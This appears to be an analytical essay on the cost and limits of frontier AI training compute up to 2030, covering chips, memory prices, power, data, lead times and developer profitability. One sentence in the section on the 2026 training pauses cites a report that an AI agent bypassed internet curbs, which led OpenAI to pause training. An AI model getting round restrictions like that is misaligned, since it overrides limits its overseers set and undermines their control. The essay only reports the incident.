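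Electricity costs just under $600 million a year, only 7% of the total cost of ownership. The model assumes that the equipment draws 71% of its maximum power on average, cooling and other overheads add 14%, and a kilowatt-hour costs 8.34 cents. On those assumptions, the site uses about 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Doubling the price of electricity would add less to the yearly cost than a modest cut in the life of the IT equipment. The site costs about $13 billion a year if that equipment lasts three years and about $7 billion if it lasts seven.

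A 90-day run on the whole site would therefore use up about $2.1 billion of the site's cost. At the cost of Anthropic's New Carlisle site, $50,000 per H100-equivalent, $38 billion buys 760,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, these could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, almost five times the estimate for Grok 4.

Another figure, from Epoch AI's database of large data centres, is $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, again excluding cooling and other uses. Of this, $30 billion pays for IT hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Per gigawatt of power for the whole site, the cost is closer to $30 billion, because some of that power never reaches a server. News reports seldom specify which measure they use, and the choice can change a site's estimated cost by almost a third.

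All these figures describe typical sites that draw their power from the grid. A developer that builds its own power plant pays more.

### Memory and the price of chips

Past cost trends will continue only if hardware keeps getting cheaper per FLOP, and the main threat to that is now the price of memory. Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025. The processor's share stayed at 13% to 14%, and the share of the advanced packaging that joins it to the memory fell from 19% to 15%.

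Uncertainty about memory prices alone puts the first figure between 48% and 56% and the second between 60% and 67%. If every component's cost were at an extreme, the ranges would widen to 42% to 62% and 54% to 73%. These overlap, so the rise is likely but not certain. Matsuoka gives a lower share of 40% to 50% for mid-2026.

Newer chips carry more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, according to Epoch AI, and the older H200 has 141. The four companies' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

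Memory's share applies only to the cost of producing the chips. Epoch AI leaves out networking, ordinary processors, cooling and buildings, so memory makes up a much smaller share of the cost of a whole data centre. If memory became 50% more expensive, the components of a chip would cost about a third more. The effect on the selling price would also depend on how much of the increase the chip designer absorbed.

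Epoch AI's series stops at the end of 2025, just before a sharp rise in memory prices. Matsuoka reports that contract prices for DRAM, the conventional memory in servers and personal computers, rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026. He expects the cost of a FLOP to fall 25% a year if memory prices return to normal from 2028, but only 10% a year if the shortage lasts until 2030. The first rate is close to the 23% implied by past improvement in chips. At the second rate, a given run in 2030 would cost more than twice as much as at the first.

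### The cost of a run in 2030

*AI in 2030* estimates that the hardware for the largest runs of 2030 will cost about $200 billion. It also extrapolates the trend in power to about 10 gigawatts. At $38 billion per gigawatt, a cluster of that size would cost $380 billion.

The two figures differ partly because the $200 billion covers only hardware, while the $380 billion also covers buildings and land. In Epoch AI's database, hardware costs $30 billion per gigawatt of server power, so 10 gigawatts of server power would require $300 billion of hardware. If the 10 gigawatts are instead the power of the whole site, $300 billion would pay for everything, including roughly $200 billion of hardware, and the two figures would be consistent.

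If they refer to the servers alone, the price and power trends look inconsistent. Epoch AI finds that the price of the largest clusters grew 1.9-fold a year, while the power draw of frontier training runs grew 2.1-fold. If both trends continued for five years, price would grow 25-fold and power 41-fold, so a gigawatt of servers would cost about 40% less in 2030 than in 2025. Nothing in recent memory prices suggests such a fall, and a more powerful chip can easily cost more per watt than the one it replaces.

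ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center* gives the same $200 billion figure, but it reports an Epoch AI study of 500 AI supercomputers, so it isn't independent support. The study also helps explain what the money would buy. The number of chips in a leading system and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. Together, these make systems 2.6 times as fast each year and about 110 times as fast after five years. A training run with 1,000 times the compute would need a further factor of about nine, from longer runs, better utilisation or several clusters working together.

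A three-month run on the $200 billion cluster costs $12.5 billion if the owner writes the cluster off over four years. On the same terms, a run on the $380 billion cluster would cost $24 billion, or somewhat less if the buildings outlast the chips. If costs keep growing 2.4-fold a year from $0.4 billion in 2025, they will reach $32 billion in 2030.

Matsuoka projects the cost of a training run in 2030 under two scenarios, both starting from $1.5 billion in 2026 and multiplying compute by 2.5 each year. If memory prices return to normal, the price per FLOP falls 25% a year, and the cost of a run grows 1.9-fold a year to $18 billion. If the memory shortage persists, the price per FLOP falls only 10% a year, and the cost grows 2.25-fold a year to $38 billion.

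These cost estimates are fairly close, but they are for very different amounts of compute. In Matsuoka's scenarios, the 2030 run uses only 39 times as much compute as the 2026 run. If compute instead grew 4.5-fold a year at his prices, the 2030 run would cost about $195 billion in the cheaper case and $400 billion in the other. His figures therefore don't support the claim that a developer could buy Owen's much larger run for the same money.

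The cost can also be estimated directly from the compute forecast. A 90-day run of 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 32 million H100-equivalents. At $50,000 each, the cluster would cost $1.6 trillion today. If performance per dollar improves 1.3-fold a year for four years, that falls to about $560 billion, including roughly $380 billion for hardware. If the cluster lasts four years, the 90-day run's share of the cost is $24 billion for the hardware alone and $35 billion for the whole site. The table uses the same price assumption to calculate what the other sums would buy.

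| Calculation | Cost of one run | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion cluster, three months of a four-year life | $12.5 billion | 3.6 to 5.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| $380 billion cluster, same terms | $24 billion | 6.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| $0.4 billion in 2025, growing 2.4-fold a year | $32 billion | not specified |
| Matsuoka, memory prices return to normal | $18 billion | 39 times the run of 2026 |
| Matsuoka, shortage until 2030 | $38 billion | 39 times the run of 2026 |
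| 10²⁹ FLOP priced from the chips | $24 to $35 billion | 10²⁹ FLOP |

A $200 billion cluster would therefore perform only a third to a half of 10²⁹ FLOP in three months. It could reach the full amount by running for six to eight months, but the cost of the run would rise in proportion. Spreading the work over several sites wouldn't lower the cost, because the developer pays for chip-hours wherever the chips are.

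Owen's statement that a model will cost "billions" to develop is therefore hard to reconcile with his forecast of 10²⁹ FLOP. A two-month run, the length he considers typical, would cost $8.3 billion on the $200 billion cluster, which may be roughly what he had in mind. But that run would use only a quarter to a third of the forecast compute. A better estimate for 10²⁹ FLOP is tens of billions of dollars, or about $100 billion if hardware stopped getting cheaper.

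The trend-based figure of $32 billion is less certain than its agreement with the direct calculation suggests. Epoch AI's range of twofold to threefold annual growth would turn $0.4 billion into between $13 billion and $97 billion over five years. Counting growth only from September 2025 to the start of 2030 lowers the central figure to $17 billion.

Matsuoka's starting point may be too high. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If final training runs took 10% to 23% of that, they cost $0.6 billion to $1.3 billion in total. The 2.4-fold trend also puts the largest run of 2026 at about $1 billion. Starting from $1 billion would lower Matsuoka's 2030 figures to $12 billion and $26 billion.

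These estimates exclude experiments. If final runs still took only 10% to 23% of R&D compute spending in 2030, a developer that did one $12.5 billion run a year would need a yearly R&D compute budget of $55 billion to $130 billion. With a $32 billion run, it would need $140 billion to $330 billion. Neither range includes the cost of staff or of serving customers. By comparison, Anthropic's entire compute bill was running at almost $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. A developer could spend less by doing fewer experiments for each final run, as MiniMax may have done, but a company at the frontier has no more advanced developer to learn from.

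## What could slow the growth of compute

A developer that could afford a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP would still need enough chips, electricity and data. In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated that these physical limits would allow a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, twice the figure in Owen's later forecast. It left open whether anyone would pay for a run that large. Fourfold growth a year from the largest runs of 2024 would lead to about the same size, so Epoch AI concluded that the trend could probably continue to the end of the decade.

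The study estimated a separate ceiling for each of four constraints.

| Constraint | What one run could use in 2030 | Largest run |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Power from sites across the US | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP |
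| Latency (unavoidable delays in computing) | up to nine months of running time | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP |

Epoch AI expected power to run short first, then chips. Its low estimates for power and data are both below 10²⁹ FLOP, so even Owen's smaller figure may be out of reach.

### Power

Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 would need about 6 gigawatts of power. It started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s. Each H100 needs about 1,700 watts, counting cooling, networking and the rest of the server, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times as large but need only about 200 times the power, because Epoch AI expected chips to be four times as efficient, a switch to 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long.

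Power supply is harder to estimate. US data centres of all kinds had a capacity of about 40 gigawatts in 2024, and growth of 15% a year would take that to 90 gigawatts by 2030. Epoch AI expected ordinary data centres to need 60 gigawatts of that, leaving 30 for AI. If the largest company had a third of the AI capacity and put 80% of it into one training run, the run could draw about 8 gigawatts.

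The 30 gigawatts left for AI is the difference between two much larger numbers, so it depends heavily on the growth rate. Epoch AI thought growth of 10% to 30% a year was achievable. With the other assumptions unchanged, 10% growth would leave AI with about 12 gigawatts and the largest run with 3, and 30% growth would leave them with about 134 and 35.

Developers have since moved faster than the central case. OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 two years earlier. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At 12 gigawatts, OpenAI would use two-fifths of the power the 2024 study expected all AI in the US to use in 2030. Estimates of demand have risen too. Epoch AI now expects the largest training runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts.

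A developer can pay for new power plants itself. In 2024, Epoch AI calculated that building and running gas plants for a cluster of H100s would add about 20% to the cost of the hardware. It expected the figure to reach 40% by 2030, because a dollar would buy eight times as much computing power while energy efficiency improved only fourfold. But later figures have performance per dollar improving 1.3-fold a year and energy efficiency 1.4-fold. If those rates hold, a dollar's worth of chips will need slightly less power each year.

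The grid is a harder problem to fix, because money does little to speed up its expansion. When Epoch AI wrote the study, a new transmission line in the US typically took about ten years, and a new power plant waited an average of five years for a connection, though gas and solar plants take less than two years to build. A developer can avoid some of the wait by buying power directly from a plant next door. But when Amazon tried this with a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, two utilities challenged the plan, arguing that it would let Amazon avoid paying its share of the grid's costs.

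So far these delays haven't stopped the largest sites from growing. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Growth looks slower from here. A June 2026 list by Epoch AI had no site that would overtake Colossus 2 before October 2027, when Google's Goodnight site should reach 2 million H100-equivalents. Hyperion should reach 3.7 million in January 2028, below the roughly 5 million that the past trend in computing capacity implies for that date. A fast builder could still start a site that isn't on the list.

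Developers can get round the limits of one site by dividing a training run among several. Each site processes part of a batch, the tokens the model processes between parameter updates, and the sites exchange results once per batch. Epoch AI calculated that a signal would take 55 milliseconds to travel round an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre connecting US data centres. Each update needs two trips, so a 300-day run could make about 240 million updates. With 60 million tokens per batch, that is enough for a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

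The capacity of the connections is a tighter limit. With a single network switch of the kind available in 2024, the sites would need about five seconds to exchange each update of a model with 16 trillion parameters, which would limit the run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Using many faster switches would raise the limit to between 3 × 10²⁹ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, at a modest cost compared with the chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* lists Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as models trained on more than one cluster. Those runs were hundreds of times smaller than 10²⁹ FLOP, and clusters can be close together, so they show that training across clusters works, but not that it would work across a continent at full scale.

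### Chips

The study estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumed that one developer could get at most a fifth of production, so manufacturers would have to make roughly 100 million. Forecasts for 2024 were for 1.5 to 2 million H100s. The 20 million estimate assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed, and implies a run of four to five months. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip and 40% utilisation, finishing in 90 days would take about 64 million H100-equivalents.

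In 2024, the bottlenecks in producing AI chips were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, could produce enough of the processors themselves, since that year's H100s needed only about 5% of its capacity for that generation of chip. TSMC was more than doubling its packaging capacity during 2024 and planned to expand it by 60% a year through 2026. SK Hynix, the leading supplier of high-bandwidth memory, expected demand for it to grow 60% a year.

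Epoch AI therefore projected that the number of AI chips would grow by 30% to 100% a year and that new chips would get 44% faster each year. Together, these rates imply that computing power would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is within that range and down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

Some signs point to a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant. They may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips, since Nvidia had not booked any sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026. Google's suppliers were speeding up at the same time. Broadcom, which ships Google's own AI chips, delivered 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second, according to Epoch AI.

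Memory now looks like a tighter limit than packaging. Its share of chip costs rose in 2024 and 2025 while packaging's share fell, and prices of ordinary memory jumped in early 2026. Memory makers had met part of the demand for high-bandwidth memory by converting production lines for ordinary memory, so a shortage of one can easily become a shortage of both. We can't tell from prices how many AI chips went unbuilt because of the shortage, but growth of 2.5-fold a year suggests it has slowed production without stopping its growth.

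If memory and packaging stopped being a problem, the number of advanced chip factories would become the limit. Epoch AI estimated that TSMC could supply enough chips for a training run of 10³⁰ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP if it devoted all its advanced capacity to AI chips until 2030. That would leave none for phones and laptops, so the estimate is best treated as an upper bound.

### Data

The Chinchilla results imply that a developer should increase parameters and training tokens together, so the compute a dataset can support grows with the square of its size. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 800 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of unique text, over 30 times as much as the largest known training sets of 2024. One pass through all of it would support a run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

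Images and video could add roughly as much data again. The internet has about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, and Epoch AI counted each image or second as the equivalent of 22 tokens of text. It called this an extremely rough guess and considered anything from 2 to 290 plausible. This uncertainty, along with doubts about quality and repetition, explains the wide range for data in the table, because a 50-fold uncertainty about tokens becomes more than a thousandfold uncertainty about compute.

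*Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025), a forum essay, argues that the figure of 20 tokens per parameter may also be too low for today's models. Meta found that 40 tokens per parameter was best for Llama 3. Other researchers found that a mixture-of-experts model that activates one in 32 of its parameters needs about six times as many tokens per active parameter as an ordinary model. Nesov multiplies 40 by six to get 240 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 2,800 trillion tokens.

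Developers can train on the same text more than once. In a 2023 experiment that Nesov cites, five passes over the same text were nearly as good as five times as much new text, and up to 15 passes were still somewhat useful. But the open models Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout used only 36 trillion and 40 trillion tokens, and 15 passes over the larger set would give 600 trillion. A developer that runs short of new text can still train the model, but gets less improvement from each FLOP.

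Synthetic data, text that models write for training other models, could remove the limit at a price. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with N parameters on D tokens, using ten times the compute of its existing model. By the Chinchilla rule, the existing model has N/√10 parameters. Epoch AI had found that step-by-step reasoning costs about ten times as much inference compute and improves answers about as much as ten times more training compute. If the existing model writes the training text in this way, the cost is:

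10 × 2 × (N / √10) × D ≈ 6 × N × D

Generating the synthetic data would take as much compute as training the new model, so using it would double the total. This calculation assumes that the developer can tell good text from bad. If it can't, models trained on each other's output may stagnate or get worse.

Reinforcement learning has since made generated data routine for problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek, for example, generated trillions of tokens to train R1. Nesov doubts how far this can go. He cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning improved a model's first attempts, but the original model solved more problems when both had many attempts. The original overtook after 8 to 400 attempts, depending on the benchmark, which suggests that training mostly helped the model find answers it could already reach. The experiment used little training by frontier developers' standards.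 Nesov allows that reinforcement learning might create new abilities with more compute, as it did for the game-playing program AlphaZero, but he had seen no public evidence of this in language models. I find that possibility more plausible after the mathematics results of 2026, although the underlying models also changed. Nobody has yet shown publicly that generated text can replace the web as a source of general knowledge.

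### Latency

Chips can process the tokens of a batch in parallel, but they have to compute the model's layers in order and finish each batch before starting the next. Buying more chips therefore can't make a training run shorter than the minimum time per batch multiplied by the number of batches.

Epoch AI estimated that each batch takes at least about 110 microseconds per layer. Each layer needs eight matrix multiplications in sequence, at 13.7 microseconds each, most of it for communication between chips. At a rounded 120 microseconds per layer, a nine-month run with batches of 60 million tokens could train a model of up to 700 trillion parameters with up to 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. The run would process 230 million batches at about a tenth of a second each. Communication between servers could raise the time per layer to 400 microseconds and lower the limit on training compute to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

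In November, Erdil (2024) also put the "latency wall" far above Owen's forecast, at 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. But Erdil found that moving data within a cluster starts to limit scaling at only 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a fifth of the run Owen expects in 2030. Developers might reach that size in about three years. Much larger batches could raise both limits. They make each parameter update more accurate, but beyond a certain size the benefit becomes small, and nobody outside the companies knows what that size is for the newest models.

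### A growing share of a limited supply

None of the four ceilings clearly rules out 10²⁹ FLOP, but the supply of chips creates a problem for the trend itself. By Owen's figures, one run's share of the world's installed AI computing power would rise from 2.5% in 2025 to about 45% by the start of 2030. If the largest run keeps growing 4.5-fold a year and installed capacity 2.3-fold, then after t years:

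share of one run = 2.5% × (4.5 / 2.3)^t

The share reaches 100% after 5.5 years, in early 2031, so the trend has to break before then.

Starting from a smaller share of the world's capacity delays the limit by only eight months. A run the size of Grok 4's, completed in 90 days at 40% utilisation, needs about 160,000 H100-equivalents. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, implies that the world had about 10 million in March 2025, which would make the starting share 1.6%. Faster growth in supply has a larger effect. If installed capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, a run that starts at 2.5% of capacity takes 31% by the start of 2030 and reaches 100% about ten months later than in the original calculation.

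Developers' total chip use will reach this limit before any single training run does, because they also need chips for experiments and customers. In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the computing power that five leading developers used at the end of 2025. The last column compares these estimates with the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably in operation.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Share of world total |
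|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |
| Total | 6.13 million | | 38% |

The total of 16 million assumes that buyers take three months to install new chips. If they take six months, only about 12 million were in operation, and the five developers used 51% of them. Ownership is distributed quite differently from use, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost everything they use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

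The leaders can grow faster than the industry by using more of the remaining chips, but not for long. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with a fifth of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. If the world's total grows only 2.5-fold a year, their share reaches 80% in three years. On the same assumptions, all five developers together, starting from 38%, would need every AI chip in the world between the end of 2027 and the spring of 2029.

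After that, keeping up fourfold growth would require the world to more than double its spending on AI hardware every year, from a level already close to $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth. The compute used for a training run could still grow faster than its developer's total compute for a time, if the developer took chips away from experiments and customers. Developers will have less room to compensate by training for longer, because Epoch AI expects training runs to reach a practical limit of nine months around 2027 (90% range: 2025 to 2029).

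If spending on chips stopped growing, the trend in training compute would end, but 10²⁹ FLOP would still be within reach. Chip makers sold about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026 and spending then stays flat, the computing power sold would rise only 1.3-fold a year as chips get cheaper. The world would then have about 225 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2030, assuming all the chips stay in use. A 90-day run of 10²⁹ FLOP would occupy 14% of them, which a very large developer might manage. A 90-day run with 1,000 times the compute of Grok 4 would occupy 71%, which seems implausible. If sales instead kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the two runs would occupy 4% and 19%.

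### Longer lead times

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, published in September 2025, the same month as Owen's forecast, is more pessimistic. It argues that investors won't pay for a thousandfold increase in compute all at once, because nobody knows what the returns will be. They are more likely to pay for a tenfold increase, wait for the new model to reach customers and then decide on the next step. Each step also takes longer to build than the last.

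| What the developer has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Have a chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new advanced chip factory built | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

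Epoch AI concludes from these figures that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and that total was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this until about 2035. The size of the delay is uncertain, since the article elsewhere estimates eight months per tenfold increase and gives four as a plausible alternative. The argument applies to a developer's total compute, and Epoch AI thought that training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another one or two years by taking a larger share of it.

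The article mentions several ways it might be wrong. Investors may learn to predict returns from benchmarks without waiting for sales. Builders can also work faster than usual, as xAI did when it completed its first Colossus site in 122 days. Epoch AI (2025) reported that developers can build gigawatt-scale data centres within two years of starting construction. That excludes the time needed to find a site, raise the money and get permits.

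The first year has gone against the forecast. OpenAI's spending on compute was set to triple in 2026, well above the earlier 2.2-fold increase, so investors evidently didn't wait for each step to pay off. The article forecast that Meta's Hyperion site would be running in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI's June 2026 list has it running by January 2028. However, the long gap before any site overtakes Colossus 2 is consistent with longer lead times. New chip factories, which have the longest lead time in the table, will matter only when demand exceeds what existing factories can make, and that hasn't happened yet.

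### What happens if spending stops multiplying

Nesov's case for a slowdown doesn't depend on construction times. His essay compares the systems used for frontier training in 2022, 2024 and 2026. Their computing power grew about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year. Cheaper computing contributed about 1.4-fold a year and higher spending the rest. A leading system cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024, and he put the 2026 system at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at $22 billion to $28 billion.

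Continuing at the same pace would require a $140 billion system in 2028, which Nesov calls "borderline plausible", and a $770 billion one in 2030. He thinks the 2030 system can't happen unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Without that success, spending on the largest system would level off, and compute would grow only 1.4-fold a year as hardware gets cheaper. He calculates that training compute will have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and that the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

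Nesov's figures for 2026 have held up. He expected Abilene to have 400,000 to 500,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, equivalent to roughly a million H100s, and in June Epoch AI projected a million H100-equivalents there for November. The $140 billion system looks less certain. It would equal about 15 million H100s, four times as many as Hyperion, so a developer would have to combine several sites. Nesov wrote in the comments that he had found too little evidence of five-gigawatt sites for 2028 to be sure that anyone would build them on time.

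Other commenters disputed the slow rate after 2028. One expected Nvidia's profit margins to shrink, which would make a data centre 30% to 60% cheaper. Nesov replied that even a 60% cut would bring his date of 2050 forward by less than three years. Another based an estimate on chip supply instead of budgets. If production grew 1.3-fold and chips became 1.2 times as efficient each year, compute would grow about 1.55-fold a year. Nesov accepted this as roughly plausible and moved his date to 2045, though he expected a crash in the early 2030s and then a recovery, rather than smooth growth. A third commenter pointed out that chip designers fund research from sales, so flat spending could also slow improvements in chips.

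The essay differs less from Owen's forecast than its title suggests. Nesov's 2028 system could train a model with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If compute then grew 1.4-fold a year, the largest run would reach 10²⁹ FLOP in about 2030. Nesov and Owen disagree mostly about what happens after that, and about whether anyone reaches 1,000 times the compute of 2025. Nesov describes the slowdown as what would follow if reinforcement learning failed to scale and no other breakthrough arrived, and says he doesn't particularly expect this to happen.

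A commenter on the essay guessed that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, AI progress would not visibly slow until 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to make full use of the chips they already have.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers can also choose to limit training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. During the pause it also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

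Pauses of this length barely affect the long-run trend. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, losing two weeks leaves the largest run about 6% smaller at any later date, and losing three months leaves it about 31% smaller. Both differences are well within the error of the estimates. These figures may overstate the loss, because the pauses applied to training and not to buying chips. A developer that resumes after three months has more computing power than when it stopped and can make up some of the lost time.

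A lasting agreement between AI companies to limit training runs could have a larger effect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to coordinate the pace of progress. If they kept the largest training run at its present size for two years, it would end up at one-twentieth of the size implied by the previous trend. But companies could still use their chips to serve customers or run experiments, so the limit would slow the growth of total compute only if it also made them less willing to buy hardware.

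## Whether AI companies earn back what they spend

Developers can keep enlarging their training runs only while someone expects the models to earn the money back. Until October 2026, outsiders had to judge whether they would from leaks and chief executives' interviews. Anthropic then published detailed accounts in the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. The evidence is now much better for Anthropic but remains patchy for OpenAI.

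### The payback on one model

A model has to earn back its development cost from its gross profit, which is the revenue it brings in minus the cost of inference. The gross margin is that profit as a share of revenue. Sales fall away when the developer or a competitor releases a better or cheaper model. The first model pays for itself if:

gross margin × revenue per month × months on sale ≥ development cost

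Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop and brings in $1 billion a month, half of which is spent on inference. The gross profit of $0.5 billion a month would cover the development cost in six months. If a rival overtakes the model after four months and customers leave, the developer recovers only $2 billion. A price cut can be just as damaging. If the developer charges 20% less and usage stays the same, revenue falls to $0.8 billion a month while inference still costs $0.5 billion, so recovering the development cost takes ten months.

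Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued that an AI company can lose more money each year even if every model earns back more than it cost. The blog post *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* discusses his example, in which each model costs ten times as much as the last and returns twice its cost. The first model costs $100 million. The next year it returns $200 million, but the company spends $1 billion on the second model and loses $800 million. The year after that, the second model returns $2 billion, the third costs $10 billion, and the company loses $8 billion.

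More generally, suppose a model costs C and returns k × C a year later, when the company spends g × C on the next model. Then:

profit on the model = (k − 1) × C

company's result for the year = (k − g) × C

A model makes money if k is more than 1, but the company makes money only if k is more than g. In Amodei's example, k is 2 and g is 10. If the company stopped raising its spending, g would fall to 1 and the company would make a yearly profit equal to the cost of one model.

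The arithmetic is right, but it should reassure investors less than it seems to. If each model costs ten times as much as the last, about 90% of all the money the company has spent is in the newest model, which has yet to earn anything. The success of earlier models is only weak evidence that this one will succeed. Amodei accepts that progress might stop being profitable at some point, and in that case he expects a one-time loss, after which the business returns to its former size.

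A bigger difficulty is that k may depend on g. A company that stopped training new models would lose customers to competitors that continued, so its last model might never return twice its cost. The blog post makes the related objection that if open-weight models catch up within six months, a developer may not be able to charge a premium for long enough.

### GPT-5 as a test

*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates OpenAI's gross profit on GPT-5. OpenAI doesn't publish revenue by model, so the paper counts everything the company sold while GPT-5 was its flagship, from 7 August to 11 December 2025. It estimates revenue of $6 billion and inference costs of about $4 billion, 40% to 50% of which went on serving users who paid nothing. That leaves a gross profit of about $2 billion, or a gross margin of about 30% (90% interval: 25% to 45%).

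OpenAI also spent about $1 billion on staff, $0.5 billion on sales and marketing, and $0.2 billion on administration. That left it with roughly nothing, even before it paid Microsoft about 20% of its revenue under their agreement.

Sevilla and colleagues used OpenAI's R&D spending in the four months before GPT-5's release, about $5 billion, as the model's development cost. GPT-5's gross profit covered only two-fifths of that. At $0.5 billion a month in gross profit, recovering the full amount would have taken ten months, or about eight if revenue had kept growing 3.4-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's trend. Recovering it in four months would have required a gross margin of 83%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months.

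The result depends largely on which development costs are counted. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. A tenth of $5 billion is $0.5 billion, which GPT-5 would have earned back in a month. So a chief executive who counts only the final run can truthfully call a model profitable even if it has earned back far less than its full R&D cost. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that their own choice is arbitrary. Their figure for GPT-5 includes research that will also help later models, and leaves out the cost of everything OpenAI learned before April 2025.

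Later evidence makes the case look slightly worse. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports on leaked audited accounts, which the Financial Times verified. They show that OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on R&D in 2025, while Sevilla and colleagues had estimated $15 billion. If their estimate for the four months before GPT-5 was too low by the same proportion, payback would have taken about 13 months. Their estimate of running costs was closer. Excluding R&D, the accounts imply an operating loss of about 13% of revenue for the year. Sevilla and colleagues had estimated a 5% loss for GPT-5's months, with a range from a 30% loss to a 10% profit.

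### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results on 2 November. Auditors check the annual accounts in a prospectus but usually not the figures for part of a year. Still, a company can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus, so these numbers deserve more trust than those in a leaked presentation.

*Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) and The Indian Express give the main figures for the first half of the year. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* covers the update most fully. The amounts below are in billions of dollars. The third-quarter compute figure is the nine-month total minus the first-half figure.

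| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as share of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 1.16 | 2.33 | 201% | −2.14 |
| First half of 2026 | 16.3 | 8.95 | 55% | −0.69 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | 9.9 | 58% | −0.57 |
| First nine months of 2026 | 33.2 | 18.8 | 57% | −1.26 |

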